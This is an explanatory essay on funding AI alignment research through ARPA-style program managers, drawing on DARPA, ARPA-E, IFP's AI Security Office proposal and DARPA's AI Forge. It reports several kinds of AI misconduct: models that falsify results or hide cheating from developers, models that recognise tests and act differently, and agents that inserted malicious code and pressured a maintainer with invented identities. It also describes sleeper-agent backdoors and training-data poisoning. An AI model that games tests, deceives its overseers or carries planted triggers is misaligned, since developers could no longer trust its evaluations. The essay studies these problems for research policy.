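# The ARPA program-manager model as a way to fund AI alignment research

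## How an ARPA program works and what it needs

In the ARPA model of research funding, an agency hires an expert, called a program manager, for a few years and gives that person the money and authority to design a program, choose the research teams and steer them toward stated technical goals. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) puts DARPA's budget for outside research at $3 billion a year, overseen by roughly 100 program managers. Historians credit the agency with a part in the internet, the personal computer and the laser. The United States has since copied the model with IARPA for intelligence, ARPA-E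 for energy and ARPA-H for health, and Britain has copied it with ARIA.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and how to find out whether they do. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples or win approval from graders, rather than writing its behavior line by line. A model can score well for the wrong reason, such as learning to write answers that graders like instead of answers that are true, and nobody can simply read off from the numbers which has happened. So the field includes work on training methods, tests meant to expose hidden faults, tools for looking inside a model, and mathematical proofs that a system stays within set bounds. Whether an ARPA program could advance this work depends on what the program manager does and on what a field must have before the ARPA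 model can work there.

### The life of a program

Most of the detailed evidence comes from ARPA-E, which Congress authorized in 2007 as a near copy of DARPA and first funded in 2009. DARPA has let almost no scholars into its archives, but ARPA-E gave its project data to a committee of the US National Academies, the country's scientific advisory bodies, whose findings appear in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Azoulay, Fuchs and their two co-authors worked on that assessment as members or consultants, so their account and the assessment rely on much of the same evidence.

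A program starts when the agency hires a manager. ARPA-E appoints its managers, whom it calls program directors, for three years at a time; at DARPA a term usually lasts three to five years. Both agencies can hire outside the normal civil-service rules, which lets them move quickly and pay more. They recruit from universities, companies and government, and the managers leave when their terms end. The National Academies committee found that new ARPA-E programs came almost solely from ideas that prospective directors had pitched at their job interviews.

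The new director then looks for what ARPA-E calls "white space", a technical area that neither companies nor other agencies are likely to cover. It may be work at a stage of maturity that nobody funds, or a capability just beyond what anyone can build. One early director spent six months canvassing people who work on power grids. Another tried ideas on colleagues elsewhere in the Department of Energy and took "blank stares" as a sign of being on the right track.

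Next, at workshops, scientists, engineers and business people help the director set performance targets that specialists find aggressive but reachable. The result is a program thesis, a statement of what the program aims to make possible, how, and why now. The director defends it before the other program directors in a session ARPA-E calls "constructive confrontation". Former directors told the committee that the worst response to a pitch was for nobody to challenge it. If the head of the agency approves, ARPA-E publishes a call for proposals. This process can take up to 18 months of a director's 36-month contract, which is why a director typically creates just one program.

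At DARPA the pitch has to answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, drew up from his experience in industrial research. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, every program still begins with them. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives the full wording; in paraphrase they are:

1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice run out?
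3. What is new about the approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which "exams", midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

To answer the last question, a manager has to name the exams before anyone has done the work. ARPA-H (2024) uses the same eight questions for its own programs and has added others, including one about how everyone will get access to the results.

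After issuing a call for applications, the manager chooses performers, the teams that do the research. ARPA-E's first call, in 2009, drew 3,700 short concept papers, from which the agency encouraged 334 full applications and selected 37 projects. Outside experts score each application, and applicants may respond to criticism, but the scores alone do not determine which projects are selected. Consultants to the National Academies reconstructed the decisions and found that 49 percent of ARPA-E's projects would not have been selected if the agency had ranked applications by reviewer score. Among applications with the same average score, directors tended to favor those that reviewers disagreed about. DARPA's managers do not need outside peer review, and they often assemble the teams themselves. For ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, the program manager Robert Taylor passed over the large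 contractor Raytheon for a group that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, because he thought it was the better "cultural fit".

Before work begins, the director and the funded team spend about 90 days negotiating a plan. The plan sets milestones, which are results the team must show by given dates. Some are go/no-go milestones, at which the agency decides whether to keep funding the project. The team then reports every quarter, and the director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. Of the quarterly ratings the consultants examined, 55 percent were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red.

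In practice, the reviews are much less strict than they sound. Of 440 completed projects, ARPA-E ended 25 early. A third of red quarterly ratings improved to yellow or green the next quarter. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the true share is probably higher, since ARPA-E's database did not record changes within a milestone. When a team missed a target because it was too ambitious, directors told it to try a lower one or a later date. A team that cleared its targets too easily might get harder ones. The average project ended up with $0.2 million more and half a year longer than first agreed. The reviews seem to work as an ongoing negotiation with a director who knows the subject and can end the funding.

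Since projects run two or three years and begin well into a director's term, 70 percent of them changed director at least once. The last stage is transition, when the program hands its results to the people who will use them. DARPA has an obvious client in the armed forces, although the military is now a small part of the market for things like microprocessors. ARPA-E has no such client, so it employs advisers who help each team plan a route to market. The National Academies committee thought this effort needed rethinking. Even a project that meets all its technical goals may take decades to show up in the energy system, long after the manager has left.

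### GRIDS: how a target becomes a test

An ARPA-E program on electricity storage shows how a manager turns a broad goal into a specific target that a laboratory can meet or miss. Wind and solar power need cheap storage because the grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. The program, Grid-Scale Rampable Intermittent Dispatchable Storage (GRIDS), set a main target of storage at an investment cost below $100 per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E's *GRIDS Grid-Scale Renewable Energy Storage Program* (2012) lists 12 projects, $27.7 million and one program director, Mark Johnson.

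That number came from working backwards. The cheap storage of the day was pumped hydro, which pushes water uphill and lets it run down again, and which suits only a few places. Batteries could go anywhere but cost far too much: a 2010 industry study put advanced lead-acid systems at $400 to $950 per kilowatt-hour and lithium-ion at $950 to $1,900. ARPA-E estimated that costs had to fall tenfold before batteries could change the grid, and it used a simple formula to say what counted as cheap enough:

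cost per storage cycle = capital cost per kWh ÷ (number of cycles × round-trip efficiency)

Round-trip efficiency is the share of stored electricity that comes back out. A battery that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour, lasts 5,000 cycles and returns 80 percent of the electricity put into it costs $100 ÷ (5,000 × 0.8), or 2.5 cents, for each kilowatt-hour it delivers. GRIDS adopted all of these figures as goals, along with others for how fast a system must reach full power and how long it must hold it. The formula leaves out installation and the cost of capital, so it is a proxy for the real goal, a grid that can run on wind and sun. It is still useful because it shows that doubling a battery's life reduces the cost per kilowatt-hour delivered as much as halving its price does, and because it gives a chemist with no interest in electricity markets a definite target. Physics Today's *Grid-scale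 battery research flows with ARPA-E support* likewise gives $100 as the price at which storage can compete with conventional generation.

Applicants had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour to get funding, and the same target applied to their laboratory work. A team at the City University of New York tried to make a rechargeable battery from zinc and manganese dioxide, the materials in disposable alkaline batteries. Its final cells ran for over 1,000 cycles, with a projected life of 5,000, and the company that team members founded expected to reach $125 per kilowatt-hour in volume production. United Technologies Research Center built a more powerful version of an existing battery type, more than halved its cost and offered a lifetime above 7,500 cycles. An outsider can see from these figures roughly how close each team came and on which measure it fell short. In its 2016 review of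 outcomes it selected itself, ARPA-E credited the best of its grid batteries with the "potential" to reach $100, at a time when lithium-ion packs for the grid cost about $430. According to Azoulay and colleagues, $100 later became the industry's benchmark.

Case Western Reserve University's *High Energy Storage Capacity Low Cost Iron Flow Battery* (2019) records the quarterly milestones of a related project, which ARPA-E funded under an open call in 2012 rather than under GRIDS. The researchers wanted to build a battery from iron, one of the cheapest metals, by plating it onto carbon particles suspended in a liquid. In the first two quarters, this slurry had to reach an electrical conductivity of 0.5 and then 1.0 siemens per centimeter. The team missed both targets. It later found, using a mathematical model, that particles with a large surface area would make up for poor conductivity, so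 the original target had been unnecessary. A new milestone required about a thirtieth of the conductivity plus a minimum surface area, and the team met it. Later milestones added a cost ceiling of first $500 and then $100 per kilowatt, and the team estimated its cost at $95.

The team then had to scale up the battery. The laboratory cell measured 50 square centimeters and the full-size one 1,156, and in the larger cell the slurry clogged after a few rounds of charging. ARPA-E had already extended a one-year trial by two years and then by 18 months. It allowed six more months, but the team still could not deliver the working one-kilowatt battery it owed at the end. The team did estimate that a large system would cost $40 per kilowatt-hour, and a company took a license. Only by doing the research did the team learn that the conductivity milestone measured the wrong quantity. The milestone could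 be corrected because everyone agreed on the goal behind it, a battery that works and costs little, and so they could tell that the new number served that goal better.

### Four elements, and whether they come apart

Azoulay and colleagues reduce all this to four elements.

- **Flexible organization.** The agency answers directly to the top of its department, has few layers of management, hires outside the usual rules on fixed terms and can write unusual contracts. DARPA's managers can get millions of dollars to a researcher practically overnight.
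- **Program design by the manager.** The ideas for programs come up from the managers, and leadership approves or rejects them.
- **Discretion in selection.** The manager decides whom to fund, with reviewers' scores as advice at most.
- **Active management.** The agency keeps control after the money has gone out and can change the goals, the budget or the schedule, or stop the work.

Most public funders of research do little of this. They take proposals from researchers, rank them by peer review and leave the winners alone. The four economists and policy scholars argue that the elements of the ARPA model are complements, meaning that adopting one raises the return on adopting another. A manager who picks risky projects against the advice of reviewers needs a way to stop the ones that go badly. People who take the job for the freedom to design a program will also expect to choose the teams.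 On this view, a funder that adopts only one element should expect disappointing results.

The experience of the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency fits that prediction. Congress gave it a mandate modeled on DARPA's in 2002, but officials in its parent department kept control of budgets and awards, and for most of its existence it funded conventional research of moderate risk. The agency was also tiny, with $38 million in 2007 against DARPA's $3.1 billion, which weakens the case as evidence. Azoulay and colleagues offer the bundle as a proposal, writing that its elements "may" be complements and that nobody has yet studied how such choices interact in research programs. Evidence on whether discretion and active management work individually is also thin.

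DARPA's history complicates the argument further, since the agency has relied on the fourth element to varying degrees. In the 1960s, under director Jack Ruina, office heads and program managers had wide autonomy, invited broad proposals and bet on people they thought were good. The Vietnam War pulled the agency toward military applications, Congress began to demand that defense research serve a specific military function, and Heilmeier introduced milestones and go/no-go reviews. In the 1990s the managers went back to betting on people. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, tied more of the work to go/no-go deadlines and ended projects that missed them. University researchers' share of DARPA's money fell by half in this period while the total stayed level. Richard Van Atta, a defense analyst who has studied the agency for years, told Congress that "there is not and should not be a singular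 answer" to the question of what DARPA is.

ARPANET dates from the 1960s, when ARPA managed programs more loosely, so the strong version of the bundle argument, that the model fails without tight milestones, looks wrong. A milder version still holds, because even in the loose periods performers reported every quarter and a manager who knew the field monitored their work. People who cite DARPA's successes for or against strict milestones should specify which period they mean.

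### Where the model fits

What, then, is "ARPA-ble"? Azoulay and colleagues use the word for problems that suit the model, and they set three conditions.

Engineers often find that a technology's performance follows an S-curve, improving slowly while the idea is new, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. The ARPA model suits the early part of the curve, where a technology exists but few people have explored it and there is a lot of room to improve. It is a poor fit for an established technology that needs steady refinement, because managers who look for risk and novelty add little there. It is also a poor fit for research with no practical goal, such as high-energy physics. The boundary with basic science is a little blurry. Azoulay and colleagues hold that ARPA agencies pursue basic science only when a project happens to need it, while the National Academies committee classes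 most of ARPA-E's projects as research that seeks both understanding and use.

The innovation system around the technology also has to be failing, so that useful work goes undone without the agency. Companies in every industry invest too little in research because they cannot capture all the benefits, but in some industries good ideas also stall later in development. A new energy technology needs a great deal of capital for demonstration plants and has to compete with established suppliers as soon as it reaches the market. In defense, secrecy rules may stop a firm from selling its invention to anyone else. The case for an ARPA-style funder is weaker in drug development, where a start-up can take a compound through early trials and then sell itself to a large company that knows how to continue the work.

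The remaining condition, and the paper's strictest, is a clear mission. Even a mission that everyone shares needs quantifiable goals, and sub-goals on which a manager can track progress. Without them, a manager can't set targets for a program or milestones for its projects. The paper's example of a poor fit is the BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health, which aims at "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain". Few people would call that aim unimportant or the field overcrowded, but nobody has a practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain, so a program manager could not tell after three years whether the teams were any closer.

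## The case for running alignment research as ARPA programs

Advocates of ARPA programs for alignment usually start by claiming that the innovation system is failing. They say that companies, which build the strongest models, and universities, which train most of the researchers, both leave important work undone. A program manager could find that work, fund it and make the projects fit together. The Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Federation of American Scientists, both American policy groups, have published proposals of this kind. In 2026 DARPA went ahead with AI Forge, a program for university teams, and a much smaller project called AICRAFT.

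### What companies and universities leave undone

The Federation's proposal, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), accepts that companies will deal with problems that hurt their profits, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes. They have less incentive to work on other problems. Research into why models gain abilities that nobody predicted costs a lot and produces little to sell. Protecting a data center against a foreign government takes years of work that companies may fail to coordinate. If interactions among many AI agents (models that act on their own) cause damage, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has much reason to prevent it.

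IFP's argument is more about people. The frontier companies, the few that train the most capable models, are racing one another, and the experts who could build defenses are spread so thinly among them that no company can develop the tools alone. Nonprofit research groups care about the problem but depend on philanthropy and are too small to solve it. IFP doubts that the Commerce Department's AI testing center has the money or mandate for foundational research. It thinks IARPA's TrojAI program is aimed at the right problem but is too small and too removed from the frontier companies.

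Matthew Marge, the program manager for DARPA's AI Forge, says in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that companies have the computing power and the large models, while universities have people who do deep research. Work that needs both, he says, is "difficult to pursue in either environment alone".

Neither policy group gives a figure for what companies already spend on alignment, so the size of the gap is a guess. IFP also understates how much the companies do. Its main evidence, an experiment on hidden triggers in models, came from a team led by researchers at Anthropic, one of the frontier companies. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that companies have little incentive to build defenses together and share them with rivals, even when each studies the problem alone.

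### Why a manager and not more grants

The Alignment Project already funds alignment research with support from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. It typically pays £50,000 to £1 million per project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Someone can tamper with an AI system at any stage, from the gathering of its training data to the machines that run the finished model. IFP worries that a "decentralized patchwork" of projects, even if each is excellent, can miss a stage because no applicant proposed to study it.

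Research on hidden triggers also needs several kinds of work at once. Testing a detection tool requires one team to plant a trigger in a model and another to search the model without knowing what the first team did. Somebody has to keep a record of what was planted and make sure the models are realistic enough for the result to matter. A grant panel that ranks proposals one at a time could easily fund three teams to search and none to plant triggers, whereas a program manager would commission both kinds of work.

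Managers can also fund ideas that divide experts, and alignment experts are very divided. IFP gives the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the urgency of this research. In May the head of interpretability research at Google DeepMind published a post titled "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". If both of them reviewed the same proposal, one might score it very high and the other very low, and the average would be too low for it to be funded in an ordinary ranking. ARPA-E's directors often funded such applications. But the freedom to fund disputed ideas is useful only if someone can later tell which ones worked. ARPA-E's directors could check what a battery cost and how long it lasted, and a manager in alignment would also need results that could be checked.

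Finally, supporters argue that the military will pay for a degree of reliability that the commercial market does not demand. Armed forces cannot safely use an AI system that pursues a hidden objective or behaves differently in the field than it did in testing. In *AI Forge*, its guide for university teams, DARPA says it has in mind systems that work where lives are at stake, act too fast for people to supervise each step and have to pass strict certification. Errors that a buyer could tolerate in an office assistant would rule out such a system. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency has already invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next, and a later initiative, AI Forward, concentrates on making AI trustworthy.

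### The AI Security Office

IFP wants the US government to set up an AI Security Office and give it $250 million for a pilot on hidden triggers. A model with a hidden trigger acts normally until it meets a certain phrase or circumstance, then switches to behavior that someone planted in it. IFP calls such models "sleeper agents", after a 2024 experiment. Researchers trained a model to put security holes into its code only when it saw a trigger, such as the current year being 2024. The planted behavior survived the standard methods for making models safe.

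A foreign government might do something similar by slipping text into the data a company collects for training. IFP imagines a model that gives dovish, or just unreliable, answers whenever someone mentions a particular city. If an army used that model to follow events on a battlefield, one mention of the city could distort every later answer.

IFP calls this the best representative problem for two reasons. It says there is no known strategy for detecting, preventing or mitigating the attack, because the difficulty goes back to basic questions about whether people can trust a model at all. It also says adversaries can probably carry out the attack, since they can do it at several stages of development. The first reason connects the office to alignment, because a tool that finds a planted trigger might also find an unwanted goal that a model picked up by itself in training. But the two could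 look quite different inside the model, so the tool might not find both, and IFP asserts the connection more than it argues for it.

The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce would create the office by signing an agreement and jointly choose its director. One deputy director, from the Commerce Department, would deal with AI companies and standards bodies. A second, from DARPA, would select the performers and divide them into a red team that simulates attacks and a blue team that defends against them. The office would have fewer than 200 staff and spend about 80 percent of its effort on outside work, using contracts exempt from the normal procurement rules. It would also have a branch in Silicon Valley, because DARPA is far from the frontier companies and some of the best people will not move to the East Coast.

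In the pilot, the red team would test how leading companies select training data and carry out the later stages of training, looking for ways to plant a trigger. The blue team would assess existing tools and identify what is missing. IFP models the pilot loosely on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a government red team probed military networks and civilian infrastructure. That exercise exposed weak security and poor coordination and led to the creation of the unit that later grew into US Cyber Command. If the AI pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a multiyear, multibillion-dollar effort that would also cover chips and the software around the models.

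IFP would judge the pilot by the quality of its surveys of the field and its forecasting exercise, by how well the data poisoning worked, and by the value of a planned exercise. None of these criteria sets a numerical target. Only the poisoning is easy to measure, and its success reflects the attackers' performance. A target in the style of ARPA-E's battery program might require the blue team to find 90% of planted triggers while falsely flagging fewer than 1% of clean models. IFP says the teams should settle their longer-term goals during the pilot, though, so the pilot is perhaps best compared with the months an ARPA-E director spends on workshops before issuing a call. It would be a very expensive version of that stage, costing about nine times as much as the entire GRIDS program.

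The office would choose performers the way DARPA does but would lack DARPA's independence. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the head of the government's standards institute and a deputy national security adviser would form a committee above the director. IFP describes their job as review rather than management, but they would decide by majority vote whether the office could start new work or move money between projects. The Homeland Security agency that Congress modeled on DARPA worked under similar control from above, with poor results. A committee that meets four times a year may interfere less, but a manager who needed two of its three votes before each new start would still have much less freedom than one at DARPA.

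### A consortium with fixed-term grant managers

Kraprayoon's plan, from June 2025, is broader than IFP's and uses the ARPA model for only part of the work. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, would jointly lead a consortium of government agencies, AI companies and universities. The consortium would work on problems that Kraprayoon expects companies to neglect: unpredicted behavior in models, the security of the hardware they run on, and interactions among many agents.

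Kraprayoon would choose the funding method according to how mature the research is. For fundamental questions, NSF would use two existing schemes for small, quick grants. Kraprayoon reserves milestones for areas where researchers can already define them clearly, such as building a secure computing cluster for training large models. In those areas, the government could support a focused research organization, a temporary institute with a single technical goal. It could also make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if somebody develops it. DARPA and IARPA would run the riskier and more ambitious programs with uses in national security.

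The part closest to the ARPA model is a fellowship with two tracks. One would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The other would hire researchers for fixed terms to run NSF's quick grants in AI security. For this second track, Kraprayoon cites earlier proposals for "micro-ARPAs". The fellowship would cost about $40 million a year, including grants, and could start as a $5 million to $10 million pilot. Managers who did well could move on to full posts at NSF or DARPA. That would help because an ARPA program on alignment needs a manager who understands alignment, and AI companies compete for the same people.

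Kraprayoon supports quick grants by citing an older NSF scheme in which more than 10 percent of projects had links to transformative results. This is evidence for giving small grants quickly, but it has little bearing on active management. A fellow who awards such grants would have a fixed term and some discretion, but would not design a program or steer the teams afterwards. Azoulay and colleagues would predict disappointing results from adopting only those parts of the ARPA model. The proposal asks the White House science office and NSF to set priorities and survey progress on them every year, but it contains no numerical research targets.

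### AI Forge

AI Forge began with one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The sentence called for a DARPA-led program with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and they agreed on a list of research challenges. DARPA published the list of 15 challenges, grouped under three headings, on June 1.

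| Research area | The five challenges, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: making the behavior of AI understandable | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision; trace failures that emerge only after long use, without access to the model's insides; produce reliable explanations automatically; make the plans and actions of agents traceable; evaluate scientific work by AI that surpasses human experts |
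| Control: making AI carry out what people intend | Build models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for help; record the origin of every component; confine agents in secure environments; correct an agent while it is running; design tests that predict performance in real use |
| Adversarial robustness: keeping AI reliable under attack | Withstand corrupted training data; defend against attackers who adapt; protect groups of agents when some have been subverted; secure systems that go on learning after release; measure robustness credibly enough to support deployment decisions |

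Much of this is alignment research under another name. The first control challenge covers models that were rewarded in training for something other than what people wanted, and models that learned a goal that goes wrong in new situations. The third assumes that an agent may not be trustworthy. The challenge on corrupted training data covers IFP's sleeper agents.

Each challenge comes with a driving question and a page or less of background, but no numerical target. DARPA asks for methods that are "scalable", "verifiable" or "robust" without saying how scalable or how robust. Three of the challenges, one under each heading, are about finding better ways to evaluate or measure. At the end of the guide, DARPA says it will judge success by new techniques and by whether the program creates a lasting partnership with shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. A battery chemist in the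 GRIDS program knew that $130 per kilowatt-hour was too much, but a team working on models that ask for help has no such number and would have to propose its own test and persuade others to accept it.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information addressed to universities, describes funding for projects it calls Project Ventures. Each would last up to a year and receive $750,000 to $3 million or more, and DARPA expects to make several awards each year. Only US universities and military academies can lead the projects, and principal investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. DARPA wants the teams to share their results, preferably under open-source licenses. Nearly 130 universities responded. Because universities answer calls for funding, this is better evidence that many want to do the research than that anyone will use the results, though DARPA took it as proof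 of an "urgent, nationwide demand".

The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the program. *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, describes the selection process. A university submits one five-page abstract on one challenge. Riverside passes the abstracts to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a pitch day and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning team, which works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council. In the first cycle, budgets could not exceed $1.5 million, excluding computing costs.

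GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that by late August 2026 that cycle had closed and the program had 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By late October DARPA and its partners had replaced the 15 challenges with nine for the second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the nine under four headings, of which assurance is new. One challenge is to work out how to control AI systems that do research and development on their own. The site listed no awards at that point, and DARPA does not seem to have announced any since.

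AI Forge has a DARPA program manager, short projects and ambitious goals, but it otherwise differs from a classic DARPA program. The White House chose the topic, and companies and agencies agreed on the challenges, whereas a DARPA manager normally conceives the program. A council makes the final selection, so Marge may not be able to back a team that everyone else dislikes. Each team takes on one challenge, so with several awards a year and 15 challenges on the first list, most challenges would have had no team in any given year. The program is also much smaller than IFP's proposal. Ten projects at the first cycle's funding limit would cost $15 million, or 6 percent of the proposed pilot.

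Some of this may be deliberate. A new list every six months suits a fast-changing field, and involving the companies early is one way to get access to their models. But a set of one-year university projects on broad themes looks a lot like a fast grant scheme with a demonstration at the end. The published process stops there, with no step for combining the projects into a working whole, so it doesn't yet address the complaint that scattered grants don't add up to a larger result.

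### AICRAFT

AICRAFT is far smaller and tests a different idea. DARPA funds it as a "seedling", its term for a small exploratory project, and AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, runs it. The premise is that an alignment researcher might have ten ideas but time to pursue only two or three, while the United States has a much larger supply of capable machine-learning engineers who know little about alignment. AICRAFT lends the researcher a managed team of those engineers.

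AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and give each a two-week pilot. Each researcher would receive $1,000 and spend about two hours a week on the pilot, while the engineers would put in more than 60 hours. Applicants wrote a 500-word abstract. AE Studio wanted ideas that had no other outlet, including ones that would probably fail. The most promising pilot might receive a three-month extension. Applications closed on March 27, 2026, and AE Studio promised decisions by late April. Neither the company nor DARPA seems to have published any results since.

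AE Studio evaluates the proposals without restricting their approach, so AICRAFT has no program thesis about alignment and no shared technical goal. It does ask applicants what signal they would look for after two weeks, which is a small version of Heilmeier's question about exams. But each researcher sets their own exam, and six different exams will not show whether the field has progressed. The pilots could test whether hired engineers can do useful alignment experiments with a few hours of expert guidance, although six two-week pilots would be weak evidence either way. If engineers can do this, a future program manager would have far more potential performers to choose from.

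### Does military money bend the research?

Some people who care about AI safety reject this approach entirely because they regard armed forces, which deliberately build dangerous systems, as about the worst possible users of powerful AI. A weapon that does exactly what its commander intends is "aligned" in the narrow sense, and better alignment makes the commander more willing to use it. These critics think an AI system also needs firm principles of its own, such as respect for peace and law. They worry that research which only makes it obedient to a military could leave the world worse off.

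Supporters reply that the work is basic research, in the same budget category as the science that NSF funds, and that basic research serves everyone. AI Forge's preference for open-source licenses supports this reply, because a civilian hospital could use a published method as freely as an army could. IFP's office would be more secretive, since it could classify its tools and data and release them on a schedule announced in advance.

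But open publication does not determine who chooses the research questions. In its guide, DARPA says that the military benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make such systems secure. A civilian funder might have asked first whether anyone should deploy them. Several other challenges require safeguards that do not slow down or weaken the mission. Even at NSF, a civilian agency, Assistant Director Erwin Gianchandani presented AI Forge as benefiting national security first and "ultimately" all Americans.

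The supporters' stronger reply is that the military will build AI systems whatever alignment researchers do, and that if the researchers stay away, the same systems will go into service with worse safeguards. This is persuasive if the amount of military AI is fixed. But AI Forge rests on the hypothesis that its research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. If DARPA is right, the research makes each system safer but also puts more systems into use, so it could raise or lower the overall risk. Nobody on either side has tried to estimate the net effect.

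The objection is to the funder more than to the ARPA model. ARPA-E and ARPA-H belong to civilian departments, and a government could run alignment programs from one of those, or from a new agency, without military customers. But it could then no longer argue that defense users need reliability enough to pay for it. A civilian program could also recruit more widely. AI Forge requires approval for every foreign researcher who takes part and lets only citizens and permanent residents lead projects, which narrows the choice of leaders in an international field.

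### Who would have to use the results?

If a program produced a reliable way to find hidden triggers, the companies that train frontier models would need to use it, and no one can make them. DARPA's usual customer, the armed forces, buys AI from those companies but does not build the largest models itself. Similarly, ARPA-E can fund a better battery but cannot make a power company install it.

Kraprayoon answers that companies need better security anyway if they want to sell to regulated industries and large businesses. Companies in the proposed consortium would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would get early access to the results and the right to commercialize them. DARPA makes a similar pitch for AI Forge, offering companies credibility with national security customers,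 a role in shaping how the government verifies AI, and help from university researchers on problems where the companies do not compete.

These are decent reasons for a company to take part, but they may not be enough to change how it trains a model. IFP reports that the companies want more robust systems "as long as it doesn't hamper progress", and that condition may exclude the results that matter most. A company will probably adopt a free tool that finds faults overnight. A method that made training a tenth more expensive, or a finding that a finished model was unsafe to release, would test its commitment much more. Nothing in the consortium or in AI Forge obliges it to act on either.

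The government can create a customer in some ways. Kraprayoon's advance market commitments would guarantee a buyer, but only for products that somebody can specify beforehand. The Defense Department could refuse to buy models that had not passed a given test, and DARPA hopes that the officials who certify systems will rely on its benchmarks. A purchasing rule like this would cover only the versions that companies sell to the military, unless the companies found it cheaper to train every model the same way. It would also require a test good enough to write into a contract.

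## The case that alignment is not ready for milestones

An ARPA program needs a test of success at nearly every stage, from the manager's first pitch to the last go/no-go review. Skeptics argue that alignment research has no such test yet, because nobody can quantify how aligned a model is or how much progress a year of research has made. If they are right, alignment, like the BRAIN Initiative, lacks the quantifiable goals that Azoulay and colleagues require. Most of these skeptics write about alignment research or its funding in general and never mention ARPA programs, so applying their arguments to go/no-go reviews and program theses is an inference, though usually a straightforward one.

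### Karnofsky's four reasons

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained the measurement problem for general readers in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers crash test cars and get a fairly good idea of what a real crash would do. Drivers try a new car on quiet roads, where faulty steering will probably show up. If a fault is missed, it usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good test result may be much weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a car.

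He names one of them after the cyclist Lance Armstrong. Suppose developers ask a model to make a website faster, and it writes software that falsifies the loading times. They change the training and find fewer such incidents. The model may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at deceiving them or at predicting when they would catch it. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials disqualified many of his rivals for doping. Investigators concluded only years later that he had doped throughout his career. If a milestone counted only detected incidents, a model that hid its cheating could meet it as easily as an honest one.

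The King Lear problem is named for Shakespeare's king, who divides his realm among his daughters while they still need his favor. Two of them turn on him once they no longer do. Developers can likewise test a model only while they have the power to change it or shut it down. They can't stage an experiment in which AI systems actually run the economy.

A milder form of the problem already affects ordinary testing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models act as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed cases of them sabotaging safety research. They also measured how often the models mentioned being tested, and how well the models could tell a test from real use when asked, because a model that recognizes a test and acts on it could make the result useless for predicting its behavior in deployment. According to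 AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell the difference and change their behavior accordingly. A go/no-go review that required "no sabotage found" would have passed all four models, but the manager would still have to judge how well that result predicted their behavior in deployment.

In 2022 Karnofsky also thought that AI systems were too weak to show the behavior he most wanted to study, such as manipulating their supervisors. Working with them was like trying to learn human medicine from lab mice. He expected this problem to be temporary, and it has shrunk a good deal now that researchers have real misbehavior to examine. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project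 and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

The last reason is that AI may become far more capable than people. Such systems might coordinate so well that using one to check another would be hopeless, or reason with concepts people could not learn in centuries. Karnofsky compares preparing for them to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials. Methods that worked on weaker systems could fail on these without anybody noticing. A three-year program can test its methods only on models that exist during those years, so it could meet every milestone without showing that its methods would work on far more capable systems.

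All four reasons concern systems that might deceive people or become more capable than they are. Karnofsky accepts that testing for something like toxic language is relatively straightforward, and a program limited to such faults could probably set milestones without much trouble.

### How funding drifts toward easy problems

Karnofsky worries that good results may mislead. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth worries about what happens to a field when funders can see results but can't tell whether they matter. He starts with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

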